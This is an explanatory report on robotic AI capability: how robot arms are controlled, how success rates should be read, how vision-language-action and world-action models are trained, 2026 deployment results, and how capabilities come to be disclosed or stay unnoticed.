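# Robots and frontier AI: what they can do, how their capability is disclosed, and what could stay hidden

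## What robotic capability is and what it means to disclose it

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through the sensors and motors of a machine, such as a robot arm, a humanoid, a ground vehicle or a drone. Robotic capability is what such a machine can do under stated conditions and with a stated amount of human help. The conditions matter because an arm that handles parcels all day in a warehouse may fail with the cups in a kitchen. Outsiders learn of a capability only when someone publishes it, sells it, leaks it or happens to test for it, so what the public knows about robots can differ from what they can do.

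### The control loop

A robot arm can put a wooden block in a bowl by repeating a short cycle. A camera photographs the table, and software uses the image to choose the next movement, such as moving the gripper to a point just above the block. Motors turn the joints until the gripper is there, or nearly there. The camera then takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats as the arm lowers the gripper, closes its fingers, lifts the block, carries it to the bowl and lets go. Engineers call this a closed control loop because each new image lets the software correct errors in the last movement. An arm that played back a fixed list of movements would miss the block if someone nudged it.

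A robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it senses into its next action. The policy is usually a trained neural network, such as a vision-language-action model (a model that already handles images and text, trained further on robot data), but it can also be a hand-written program. The *end effector* is the working tip of the arm, here a two-fingered gripper. Many policies output only a target for the end effector and never command the motors directly. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general-purpose AI models that controlled a real two-armed robot with such targets. Each target had seven numbers per arm: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens.

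Working out the joint angles that will put the gripper at the target is *inverse kinematics*. In the simplest case the arm has two links, of lengths *a* and *b*, and moves in a flat plane. If the target lies at distance *r* from the shoulder, the elbow has to bend away from straight by an angle θ, where

cos θ = (r² − a² − b²) / 2ab

With two 30 cm links and a block 50 cm away, θ is about 67 degrees, and the elbow can bend to either side. At 60 cm the arm is straight and there is only one solution, and beyond 60 cm there is none. Real arms have more joints and need more calculation, but their reach is limited in the same way. In one task, Leet and colleagues had models stand bottles upright. The bottles lay so far from the robot's base that the shoulder and elbow were almost fully extended, which left few usable grasps, and a limit on the gripper's tilt made the task harder. The models stood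 one bottle upright in six of 180 trials and did not stand two upright in any trial.

The arm seldom lands exactly on its target because it sags under its own weight and an object's apparent position shifts with the camera's angle. Leet and colleagues found that these imperfections caused problems for every model, but the stronger ones compensated better. The new image at the end of each cycle mattered in their bowl-stacking task because the bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper's width reading was the same whether it held a bowl or had closed on nothing. The only reliable check was to lift and look. The stronger models did this consistently, while the weaker ones often misread the gripper and wasted moves regrasping a bowl they already held.

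Timing is another limit. *Control frequency* is the number of commands the robot receives per second, and *latency* is the delay between an image and the action that follows from it. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimated that keeping a legged robot on its feet takes about 83 commands per second, or one every 12 milliseconds. The language models they tested answered once every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation between answers, which nobody can do with a real robot.

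An arm fixed to a table can wait while a model works out the next move, but long pauses cause problems. In the trials by Leet and colleagues, the slowest model sometimes left the arms outstretched for so long that one overheated and the trial ended early. And if the arm is putting a block in a bowl and someone moves the bowl during the pause, the block goes where the bowl used to be. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a broad evaluation of one general-purpose model on robots, lists such outdated observations among the remaining obstacles to practical use. A common remedy is to let a slow model set the targets while simple, fast software carries them out. In the simulated tests in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), that software sent the arm 25 commands per second.

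### Reading a success rate

A *success rate* is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task by a stated criterion. Suppose the arm lifts the block in all ten attempts but drops it short of the bowl each time. Its success rate is zero, yet a scoring scheme that rewards partial progress might give it 60 out of 100. Leet and colleagues used such a scheme. Their best models averaged 45 to 48 percent, mostly from partly completed tasks, and full completion was relatively rare.

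The time or number of moves allowed also changes the result. Leet and colleagues stopped each trial after 40 actions. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps on RoboDojo, a benchmark of robot manipulation tasks, and success roughly tripled.

The number of attempts also matters. A robot with a true success rate of 74 percent will get a perfect score in about one in twenty ten-attempt tests, so a perfect run of ten is weak evidence of reliability. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99 percent of the time takes about 300 attempts without a failure.

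### Why physical skill lagged behind language

For a long time, a robot's weak part was its policy, not its hardware. The evidence comes from *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot from a distance to do work or record training data. In *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experienced operators steered real robot arms through the benchmark's 18 physical tasks and succeeded every time. The best of the ten trained policies tested on the same tasks, as of July 2026, succeeded in 12.8 percent of trials.

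Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet. No comparable store of robot actions exists, because a useful record has to pair video with the motor commands that produced the movement. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that the text and images behind a large vision-language model would take a person roughly 100,000 years to read and view, while the largest reported set of teleoperated robot data covers about one year. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that a large pooled collection of robot data held about 1/200,000 as many tokens, the small units into which models divide data, as the text used for large language models. Robot data is also slow to collect. Google's RT-1 project needed 13 robots and 17 months to record 130,000 episodes, according to *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines*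 (2024). The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (April 2026) still named the data shortage as a central problem.

The shortage is worse for tasks that involve handling objects. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Robots that walk or fly can practise at little expense in *simulation*, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, but simulation reproduces friction and small deformations poorly, and grasping depends on both.

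Goldberg concluded that general-purpose robots would take 100,000 years at the current rate of data collection. The figure is a provocation, and Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, a company that follows the article's recommendation to put robots to work on narrow jobs and save the data. It also depends on the assumption that robots need as much robot data as language models need text. That assumption has looked weaker since September 2026, when researchers found that the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra could steer robot arms without extra training to do so.

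### Four levels of capability

"The robot can put a block in a bowl" may mean any of four things.

| Level | The block and the bowl | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Result in simulation | A simulated arm puts a simulated block in the bowl | Sag, friction, camera error, damage |
| Success on a real robot | A laboratory arm does it at least once | How often, how fast, and with which other blocks |
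| Reliable work without help | An arm does it shift after shift and nobody steps in | Whether anyone can build and service a thousand such arms |
| Fleet made and maintained in numbers | Thousands of arms do it at many sites, with spare parts and technicians | How difficult the fleet's task is |

The highest results by far come from simulation. *HexaShell* (2026), a system that lets AI coding agents operate robots, completed 83.7 percent of simulated RoboDojo episodes (1,054 of 1,260) in October 2026. Expert human operators averaged 76 percent in the same simulator in July, though the two averages weight the tasks differently. Success in simulation does not guarantee safe behaviour on real robots. The model that Zhang and colleagues tested outscored all 40 public robot policies in simulation, but they had to halt their trials on real arms because it kept issuing unsafe commands and damaged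 the hardware.

The gap between succeeding once at a real task and doing it dependably is just as large. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) sorted robot tasks into five stages, from early research to production deployment. In February 2026 they placed warehouse picking in production, with reliability above 99 percent and possibly 99.9 percent. They based the reliability estimate on interviews with roboticists, so it is less certain than a measured rate. A robot that moves 600 items an hour would fail six times an hour at 99 percent and once every 100 minutes at 99.9 percent.

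"Without help" is also a matter of degree. Goldberg describes Ambi's sorting machines as fully autonomous, but also says that they drop a package a few times an hour and a person then helps. A claim of autonomy is not very informative unless it includes how often people intervene.

The number of robots a firm or an army owns doesn't measure how skilled they are. Amazon has deployed more than a million robotic units, but Rivière and Denain note that most have limited autonomy. A firm or an army may own one highly skilled prototype and no fleet, or a large fleet that follows simple routes. An outsider needs to know both the skill level and the count to judge its robotic capability.

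### What can go undisclosed

Disclosure can be partial too. A video of the block dropping into the bowl shows that a real robot succeeded once, but not how often it succeeds. RoboDojo requires much more for a verified leaderboard entry. Entrants must release the trained model, the code and instructions for reproducing the result. The organisers test the model on layouts the entrants have not seen and release videos of the tests.

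Four different things may stay out of view:

- A *research finding* is knowledge, for instance a training method that doubles the success rate with the block. It fits in a file and a handful of people may share it.
- A *prototype* is a working machine. Hiding it means controlling a building and the people who enter it.
- A *deployed fleet* involves factories, suppliers, operators and sites, so its existence is much harder to conceal. How well it works, and how often a person takes over, can remain private even when the machines are in plain sight.
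- A *latent capability* is something an existing model can already do that nobody has yet tested or announced. There may be no laboratory notebook or machine for anyone to find.

GPT-6 Astra is a recent case of latent capability. When OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, the company demonstrated the model's computer use in areas such as game development and electrical engineering. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that about a week later an OpenAI robotics employee posted the results of giving the model a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and that other people's demonstrations spread quickly. The model's measured skill then kept rising, although the model stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues recorded a 22 percent success rate on simulated RoboDojo tasks in September. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reported 82 percent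 in October, after its researchers let the model study recorded demonstrations and gave it more steps. A public score for this kind of model is therefore best read as a lower bound on its capability.

### Secret, unpublished and unnoticed

Capabilities go undisclosed for different reasons. A capability is *secret* when its holder deliberately tries to stop others from learning of it, through classification, confidentiality agreements or locked laboratories. It is *unpublished* when people inside the organization know of it but have simply not reported it, perhaps because the paper is half written or the result seems too minor to announce. It is *unnoticed* when even the developer does not know of it, because nobody has run a test that would reveal it.

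Suppose a company's robot arm could put any block in any bowl 999 times in 1,000. If the company restricts the results to a few cleared employees, the capability is secret. If the logs are on a shared drive until someone has time to write them up, the capability is unpublished. RoboDojo allows for this by letting teams test their policies privately for as long as they like, without releasing code or models. If the arm has only ever handled bottles, so no one has seen what it can do with blocks, the capability is unnoticed.

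The distinction between secret, unpublished and unnoticed capabilities matters because each comes to light in a different way. A secret capability comes out through a leak, an inspection or a decision to declassify it. An unpublished result becomes public as soon as someone decides to release it, and a reporting rule can force that decision. Reporting rules can't reveal an unnoticed capability, because nobody knows about it. Only testing can find it, and outsiders can do that testing if the model is on public sale.

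The *hidden lead* is the time between a developer reaching a capability and outsiders learning that it exists. For Astra's skill with robot arms, it ended about a week after release, but it is unclear when it began. The first widely seen demonstration came from OpenAI's own robotics staff, so the skill may have gone unnoticed until then, or the company may have known of it before the launch and not published it.

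## Models trained on robot data and how they perform at work

GPT-6 Astra can steer a robot arm without training for that arm, but the established way to build a robot control policy is to train it on recordings of robots, and increasingly of people, doing physical work. This usually produces a vision-language-action model (VLA).

### Inside a vision-language-action model

Many later systems resemble the design of π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0*, 2024). π0 builds on a *backbone*, a network that had already learned from images and text on the internet. This backbone is PaliGemma, an open-source model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It supplies knowledge that robot recordings mostly lack, such as what a bowl looks like and which object on a table the word "block" refers to. PaliGemma is also small, so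 it runs quickly, which matters for controlling motors in real time.

Developers then train the model on demonstrations. A person teleoperates a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, joint angles and commands, and somebody labels the recording with an instruction such as "put the block in the bowl". Black and colleagues used more than 10,000 hours of robot data. They recorded 68 tasks on seven robot configurations, with one or two arms, fixed or on wheels, and added a public dataset from 22 robots.

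To let the model output movement, Black and colleagues attached an *action expert*, a smaller network of 300 million parameters. It uses the backbone's internal activity to produce numbers for the joints or grippers. At each call, the whole model receives two or three camera images, the instruction and the current joint angles, and returns the next 50 actions.

In pre-training, the model learns from the whole mixture of good and poor demonstrations. In post-training, it learns a particular job, such as folding laundry, from carefully chosen examples. Black and colleagues argue that each stage makes up for a weakness in the other. Skilled operators seldom make mistakes, so a model trained only on their best work gets almost no examples of recovering from one. Training only on the rougher recordings provides plenty of these examples, but the resulting model works slowly and unreliably.

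### From action tokens to flow matching

Earlier VLAs had no action expert. *RT-2* (2023), the Google model that made the approach well known, output its actions as tokens, much as a language model outputs text. For example, suppose a gripper can move within a range of one metre and an engineer divides that range into 256 bins, each about 4 mm wide. "Move to 50 cm" becomes "bin 128", which the model can produce like any other word, so the backbone needs hardly any new components. But the model produces tokens one at a time, and fifty actions with seven numbers each would take 350 tokens. The width of the bins also limits how precisely the model can specify a position. Black and colleagues found that dexterous tasks, which need rapid and precise commands, were a major challenge for VLAs of this type.

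Their alternative is *flow matching*, which image generators also use. It produces all 50 actions together, as continuous numbers, by starting from random noise and adjusting it in small steps towards a sensible movement.

Let A be a demonstrated sequence of actions and ε a sequence of random numbers of the same size. During training the computer picks a value τ between 0 and 1 and blends the two:

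A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. As τ rises, the blend moves from one to the other in a straight line, and its rate of change is always A − ε. That difference is the target velocity. The network v receives the blend, the value of τ and the robot's current observation o (images, instruction and joint angles), and training reduces its average squared error:

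L = E ‖v(A_τ, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, ε − A, but their rule for generating actions adds the network's output to the noise, which works only if the target is A − ε.

For example, suppose the demonstrated position is 10, the noise is −2 and τ is 0.25. The blend is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−2) = 1, and the target velocity is 10 − (−2) = 12. Moving from the blend at that velocity for the remaining three quarters of the way gives 1 + 0.75 × 12 = 10, the demonstrated position.

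When the robot is working, the computer starts with fresh noise and no demonstration blended in. It uses the network to predict a velocity, moves the noise a tenth of the way along it, and repeats. After ten steps, the noise has become 50 usable actions.

A simpler network could output the actions directly and train on their squared error, but it would fail where people do the same job in different ways. If half the demonstrators carried the block to the left of a vase and half to the right, the answer with the smallest average error would be the midpoint, which sends the block into the vase. Flow matching also averages at first, when the blend is nearly all noise and doesn't show which side to take. After a few steps, the half-formed movement leans one way, and most of the training examples that looked like it ended on that side, so the remaining steps carry it further that way. Different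 starting noise can produce a different route, but each route goes round the vase.

Tokens are still used in training. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) train the backbone of *π0.7*, Physical Intelligence's successor model, on tokenised actions because this training is comparatively stable. The action expert uses flow matching, and they block its error signal from altering the backbone.

### Action chunks

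Engineers call the block of 50 actions an *action chunk*. One chunk lasts a second on a robot that takes 50 commands a second, so the large model doesn't have to run 50 times a second. The movement is also smoother than if the model generated each action separately.

Every action in a chunk depends on images from before the chunk began, so the arm can't react to a change until the next chunk arrives. Ai and colleagues therefore have their robots execute only the first 15 or 25 actions of each chunk before switching to a new one, which on most of the robots means a correction every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Because the arm keeps moving while the model computes the new chunk, they simulated delays of up to 12 commands, or 240 milliseconds, during training so that each new chunk joins smoothly onto the movement under way.

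### World-action models

A VLA goes straight from the present images to an action. A *world-action model* also predicts what the cameras will show next. DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model from the chip company NVIDIA, is one of the larger examples. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says these models predict a separate frame for each camera on the robot's hands and head. It argues that a policy can generalise only as far as it can anticipate the consequences of its own actions, which limits how far ordinary VLAs can generalise. AWS has a commercial interest in robot companies moving to models that need more computing power, and Telexistence, the robot company it discusses, still deploys VLAs.

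There is good reason to think that predicted images help. If a model has one picture of the gripper above the block and another of the gripper closed around it, it only has to work out the movement that connects them. Roboticists call this an *inverse dynamics* problem, and it is much easier than choosing a movement from scratch. When Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 pictures of the near future during training, it learned significantly faster, and they limited the pictures to a quarter of the examples. Predicting images also lets developers use another source of data, since a network can learn how scenes change from video that has no motor commands attached.

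Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, built a world-action model that connects one part for video to another for actions. They tested two ways of connecting them, one designed for inverse dynamics, and more training data improved the robot's success with both.

The two families overlap. π0.7 is a VLA, but a separate model can supply it with images of how the scene should look in a few seconds. These images take time to generate, so developers have to decide how often the robot gets a new one.

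### A slow planner and a fast controller

π0.7 takes the division between a slow model and fast software further, with four layers:

| Layer | What it outputs | How often it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Language planner | The next subtask, such as "open the fridge door" | When the subtask changes |
| Image model | Pictures of the scene after a little progress | At each new subtask, or after four seconds |
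| VLA | A chunk of 50 actions | Every 15 or 25 actions |
| Joint controller | Motor effort that moves each joint to its target | 20 or 50 new targets a second, depending on the robot |

The planner and the image model run in the background, and the VLA uses their latest subtask and pictures without waiting for new ones. The image model is the largest network in the system, but it runs only every few seconds. It is based on a 14-billion-parameter image generator, while the VLA has about 5 billion parameters.

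A person can also take the planner's place. Ai and colleagues talked a robot step by step through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task outside its training. They then trained the planner on records of this coaching, and the robot could do the whole task without help. Coaching is far less work for an owner than teleoperating hundreds of new demonstrations.

### Where the training data comes from

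Teleoperation gives the most directly useful data because it records the robot's own camera images and commands, but it is slow. The 10,000 hours used to train π0 amount to little more than a year of continuous recording.

Simulation costs less but models friction poorly. Developers can now train a simulator on recordings instead of writing its physics by hand. *DreamFAR* (2026), a project from Amazon's robotics laboratory and three American universities, trained a network on teleoperation data to predict what a robot's cameras would show after each command. A person can steer the simulated robot in real time at ten updates a second, and the predictions stay coherent for minutes. The network covers more than 1,000 tasks, and the project used it to evaluate policies and produce extra training data. A simulator of this kind still needs teleoperation data, but it lets developers get more use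 from the data they have.

Video filmed from a person's own viewpoint, usually with a camera on the head, is far more plentiful. Ma and colleagues assembled 50,000 hours of it and released the collection for anyone to use. They started with about 104,000 hours from five sources and cut passages where the hands were out of view, the estimated hand position jumped implausibly, or little was happening. About 81 percent of the remaining footage came from internet videos.

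A human hand has no gripper and no motor commands, so Ma and colleagues had to convert hand movements into a format a robot could use. They described each hand with eight numbers: three for the position of the wrist, four for its orientation and one for how far the "gripper" is open, which they took from the gap between thumb and index finger. They expressed all of this relative to the camera, so that "20 cm to the left" means the same thing in every video. Two hands give 16 numbers, and a two-armed robot can use the same format. The conversion loses a lot of information, including the movements of the other three fingers and how hard a hand squeezed, which video doesn't record. Ma and colleagues also left out walking, because people's head and body movements in such videos often have little to do with the task.

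Even so, the human video helped. Ma and colleagues trained models on between 100 and 50,000 hours of it, gave each the same further training on robot data, and tested them in simulated scenes unlike those in the robot data. Each doubling of the hours of video raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 100 to 50,000 hours takes about nine doublings, and a tenth would take another 50,000 hours. Success rose faster when the added hours covered new tasks and places than when they showed more of the same.

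The human video also improved performance on real robots. On four tasks with an unfamiliar tablecloth and changed lighting, average success was 2.5 percent without the video and 67.5 percent with it. In a harder test, the robot attempted 20 tasks without further training for them. A model trained on 14,600 hours of robot data succeeded 20.0 percent of the time, and adding 45,900 hours of human video raised that to 30.5 percent.

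These results weaken but don't overturn Goldberg's argument that robots are 100,000 years short of data. Some of the missing experience can come from people, but fifty thousand hours is less than six years of video, and a robot that fails seven times in ten is not ready for work. On RoboDojo, the model trained on human video scored 14.17 percent after further training on robot data, far below human operators and below GPT-6 Astra's scores in simulation.

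The remaining source of training data is robots that already have jobs. Apptronik, which makes the Apollo humanoid, collects data at customers' sites, including those of the carmaker Mercedes-Benz. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of robot deployments, reports that Apptronik uses this data to train Gemini Robotics, Google's family of robot models. Working robots also record failures that a demonstrator would avoid, which can be useful if the developer labels them. Ai and colleagues included their robots' earlier test runs, mistakes and all, in π0.7's training data, and tagged each run with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any errors. At work, π0.7 is always prompted for quality 5, no mistakes and a faster pace than most of the recordings. Versions trained without the tags or without the old test runs performed worse on every task compared and completed far fewer tasks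 per hour.

### Results from 2026

π0.7's main achievement is that one model does the work of several. Physical Intelligence had previously trained separate specialists to make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes, using *reinforcement learning*, in which a robot improves through its own attempts. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 performed about as well as each specialist without any extra training for the task, and it completed more laundry and more boxes per hour. Part of the explanation is that π0.7 had learned from the specialists' recorded runs, so it inherited skills that they had acquired the hard way.

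Tests under unfamiliar conditions are better evidence of generality. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data, π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than its predecessors. Ai and colleagues also reversed a familiar chore, instructing the robot to put rubbish in the tub for dirty dishes and the dishes in the bin. Older models tended to repeat what they had practised regardless of the instruction, and π0.7 did this much less often. In another test, π0.7 folded shirts using a pair of longer, heavier industrial arms that had never folded laundry. It matched expert operators, but they were also teleoperating those arms for the first time, so the result shows that the skill transferred but not that it reached a practised human standard.

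Generalist, a start-up that buys its robot arms and sells the software to run them, aimed to do a few jobs dependably. It released GEN-1 in April 2026. According to company figures in the trade publication The Robot Report, models trained from scratch on a set of tasks succeeded 19 percent of the time on average, compared with 64 percent for Generalist's earlier model GEN-0 and 99 percent for GEN-1. Because the tasks were the same, the comparison is good evidence that broad pre-training helps. Generalist also claims that GEN-1 works almost three times as fast as the previous state of the art (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

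Long unbroken runs are more informative than an average success rate. The research firm Sacra reports that GEN-1 packed blocks 1,800 times in a row without help, and that it folded boxes and serviced robot vacuum cleaners for more than 200 consecutive cycles each. A robot with a true success rate of 98.5 percent would complete 200 cycles in a row about one time in twenty. To have the same chance of completing 1,800, it would need a rate of about 99.8 percent. If Generalist attempted several long runs and published the best, the evidence is weaker. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) quotes the company as saying that GEN-1 "crosses into production-level success rates". That is plausible for these tasks in the company's own workspace, but the results don't show how the model would cope with a task or a room that Generalist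 did not choose.

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, tested its robots with that kind of unfamiliarity and published the results for Helix 2.5, the model that controls them, on 17 September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put robots to work there with no new training. The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 56 percent of trials. A version of the model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9 percent. Ma and colleagues drew the same lesson from their public data, but Figure's result was on a humanoid and at a higher level of performance.

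Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) describes Amazon's FAR-1, a 62-billion-parameter model that takes in text, images and depth maps (pictures that record the distance to each point). It outputs the outlines of objects, their distances and predicted future images, so a single network can replace the separate tools that many robots use for recognising objects and locating them. Only some parts of the model run for any one input, which keeps it fast. Amazon says it can give a short answer to a new camera image in under 200 milliseconds.

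Amazon's published scores for FAR-1 measure perception. FAR-1 scored 58.1 at finding and outlining objects from a written description, compared with 54.1 for SAM 3, a specialised model from Meta. This skill helps a robot pick one bottle from a crowded shelf, but the scores don't measure how often the robot succeeds.

The success rates from Generalist, Figure and Ma and colleagues come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the models. They do suggest that a robot's reliability still depends heavily on how closely its job and surroundings resemble its training data. The rates were 99 percent on jobs the developer had selected and trained for, 56 percent on known chores in unfamiliar homes, and 30.5 percent on tasks with no specific training.

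### Why the last few percent decide usefulness

Most jobs are a series of steps, and one failed step can ruin the whole job. If a robot completes each step with probability p, and failures are independent, it completes n steps in a row with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent per step, a robot completes a 50-step job about 60 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
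|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

By the same arithmetic, a modest improvement in skill at each step can greatly raise the success rate for the whole task. If making a bed took 20 steps, Figure's rise from 9 to 56 percent would correspond to a rise from about 89 to 97 percent success per step. To finish the bed 99 times in 100, the robot would need 99.95 percent success per step, so its errors would have to fall from about one step in 35 to one in 2,000.

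Treating the steps as independent is a simplification, because a robot that has misjudged the weight of a blanket will probably misjudge it again on the next step. Recovering from mistakes raises the success rate. If the robot detects every failed step and can retry it once with the same 99 percent chance of success, each step succeeds 99.99 percent of the time and the 50-step job 99.5 percent. If it detects only half its failures, the job succeeds about 78 percent of the time. Much therefore depends on whether a policy can detect and correct its own mistakes. Generalist says that when someone knocked a small metal washer in GEN-1's grip, the robot could set it down and grasp it again, or push it partly into its slot and use the slot to adjust its hold. A second attempt helps only if the first leaves the task recoverable, which it might not if the robot dropped the washer on the floor.

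### Robots in warehouses and factories

Most of Amazon's more than one million robots carry things. Only a few thousand are arms that pick up goods or parcels, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), which cites an October interview with Scott Dresser, an Amazon robotics executive. The carrying robots slide under a shelf unit, lift it and bring it to a worker. This saves a lot of walking, and the robots don't have to do the difficult part, which is picking one item out from among the others.

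Vulcan, a robot arm with a sense of touch, attempts the difficult task of taking items from crowded compartments, including those about 2.4 metres up that people need a ladder to reach. Between January and March 2025 it tried to extract 5,157 items and succeeded with 4,690, or 90.9 percent. Those attempts exclude the roughly 19.4 percent of requests that it passed to people because its software found no workable plan. If each remaining request led to a single attempt, Vulcan filled about 73 percent of all requests.

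That is well short of the 99 percent or more that Rivière and Denain estimated for warehouse picking, although Vulcan's compartments are harder than an open bin and its figures are older. Amazon can still use the robot because a person is on hand to take over. But each handover sends the shelf unit on an extra trip to a human worker, which adds traffic to a crowded floor. An arm that fails one time in ten can save or waste labour, depending on how easy its failures are to pass on.

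Small gains matter at this volume. Robin, an arm that picks parcels from a pile, used to choose its grasps by fixed rules and succeeded 92.28 percent of the time. Amazon then trained a model on records of real grasps to predict which would hold. The success rate rose to 93.73 percent, which cut failures by almost a fifth.

Amazon expects to more than double its number of arms in 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027, but its plans do not always last. In October 2025 it presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms, in Greenawalt (2025), *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*. According to a note on the same page, dated February 2026, Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations, though the underlying technology is still used elsewhere. Such a quick withdrawal, four months after launch, is a reason to wait until a robot's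 second year before counting it as deployed.

Humanoids do a narrower range of work. Agility Robotics reports that its Digit robots have moved more than 100,000 totes, or plastic storage boxes, for the logistics company GXO. A picking arm that handles 600 items an hour would make about as many movements in a week of continuous running. *ROSA* (2026), a paper on software for running robot fleets, reports that Figure's robots have handled sheet metal at the carmaker BMW. It describes the likely near-term arrangement as a "robot factory", where general-purpose robots carry out known tasks and human operators deal with the exceptions. Companies have put humanoids where the objects are uniform, the route is short and help is close by. A simpler machine could do many of these jobs, so the case for a humanoid depends on whether it can later learn others without the building having to be redesigned.

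### Prospects for the home

Homes offer none of these advantages. Each has a different layout, the objects are soft or fragile, and nobody is on shift to deal with exceptions. At the success rate Figure measured in September, a robot with ten chores a day would leave four or five unfinished. At 99 percent, it would leave one unfinished every ten days, which an owner might accept if the failure didn't break a glass or block a staircase.

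Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reports that Adcock is promising robots that can work for hours in homes they have never seen, and that Adcock's claims face fresh scrutiny. If a chore takes ten minutes, four hours of work is 24 chores. A robot that finishes 56 percent of its chores has about a one in a million chance of completing all 24 without a failure, and even at 97 percent the chance is only about half. A change of training data raised the success rate from 9 to 56 percent, so another large rise is believable. Until that happens, a household robot will need either a patient owner or a remote operator, who would be a stranger watching the living room through a camera.

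## General-purpose models that control robots directly

π0.7, GEN-1 and Helix 2.5 all learned from recordings of physical work. Engineers can also connect a robot arm to a general-purpose model, the kind people use for writing and coding, and let that model decide where the gripper goes. Under *direct control* the model chooses every motion target itself, with no trained robot policy between it and the arm. The connecting software, or *harness*, supplies the model's prompt, camera images, memory and tools. Researchers had tried this with GPT-4, which needed separate software to find the objects. Direct control became a serious rival to trained policies only in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra.

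### One episode, turn by turn

Zhang and colleagues built a harness of this kind for the RoboDojo benchmark. In one of the simpler tasks, several objects lie in front of a simulated two-armed robot. The robot has to lift the one named in the instruction, say a pair of scissors, by at least 10 cm.

Before the first move the model receives a description of the robot and its coordinate system, the instruction, and a short "recipe" that explains the task and its scoring but lists no movements. Then a cycle begins:

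1. The harness sends three colour images, one from a head camera and one from each wrist. With them come 14 numbers giving each gripper's position, orientation and opening, along with the joint angles and the number of simulation steps left. The model gets no depth measurements and no object positions, so it has to estimate from flat pictures how far away the scissors are.
2. The model replies with new values for any of the 14 numbers, for instance a position for the right gripper just above the scissors. Whatever it leaves out stays as it is. Its only other option is to give up.
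3. Ordinary software checks the target. If the arm can't reach it, the model gets an error message and nothing moves. If the arm can, the software plans a path for the joints and carries it out.
4. The harness sends fresh images and reports how far the gripper ended up from its target, perhaps 20 mm.

The episode ends when the simulator registers success or when the model gives up, uses all 100 of its turns, or runs out of simulation steps. Zhang and colleagues left out ready-made commands such as "pick" and "place" because these would solve part of the task for the model.

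The feedback in the fourth step matters a great deal. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues reversed the coordinate axes without explaining the change, although the permitted range of coordinates in the model's instructions also changed sign, which gave it a clue. On its fifth turn, the model saw the near edge of the table where it had expected the scissors and noted that it had confused forward and back. It lifted the scissors on turn 19. The model succeeded on four of eight layouts with the axes reversed, and could solve all eight without the reversal.

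### The RoboDojo results

The RoboDojo benchmark has 42 simulated tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra 50 times on each, for 2,100 trials, and compared it with the 40 trained policies that were on the public leaderboard on 10 September 2026. Astra's average success rate was 22.48 percent. The best trained policy, a vision-language-action model called DM0.5, averaged 19.34 percent. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.88 percent with the same harness, and DeepSeek-Flash scored 1.92 percent in a shorter run of 420 trials.

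The averages hide two very different profiles:

| Task group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

The differences are larger on single tasks. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into position in 60 percent of trials, while no trained policy exceeded 0.7 percent. It arranged digits into the largest possible number 60 percent of the time, against 4.7 percent for the best policy. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59.3 percent of the time, and it built a tower of blocks in 2 percent of trials, against 78.7 percent. In a task based on mahjong, it could pick out the matching tile but never finished adding it to the row, which the best policy did nine times in ten.

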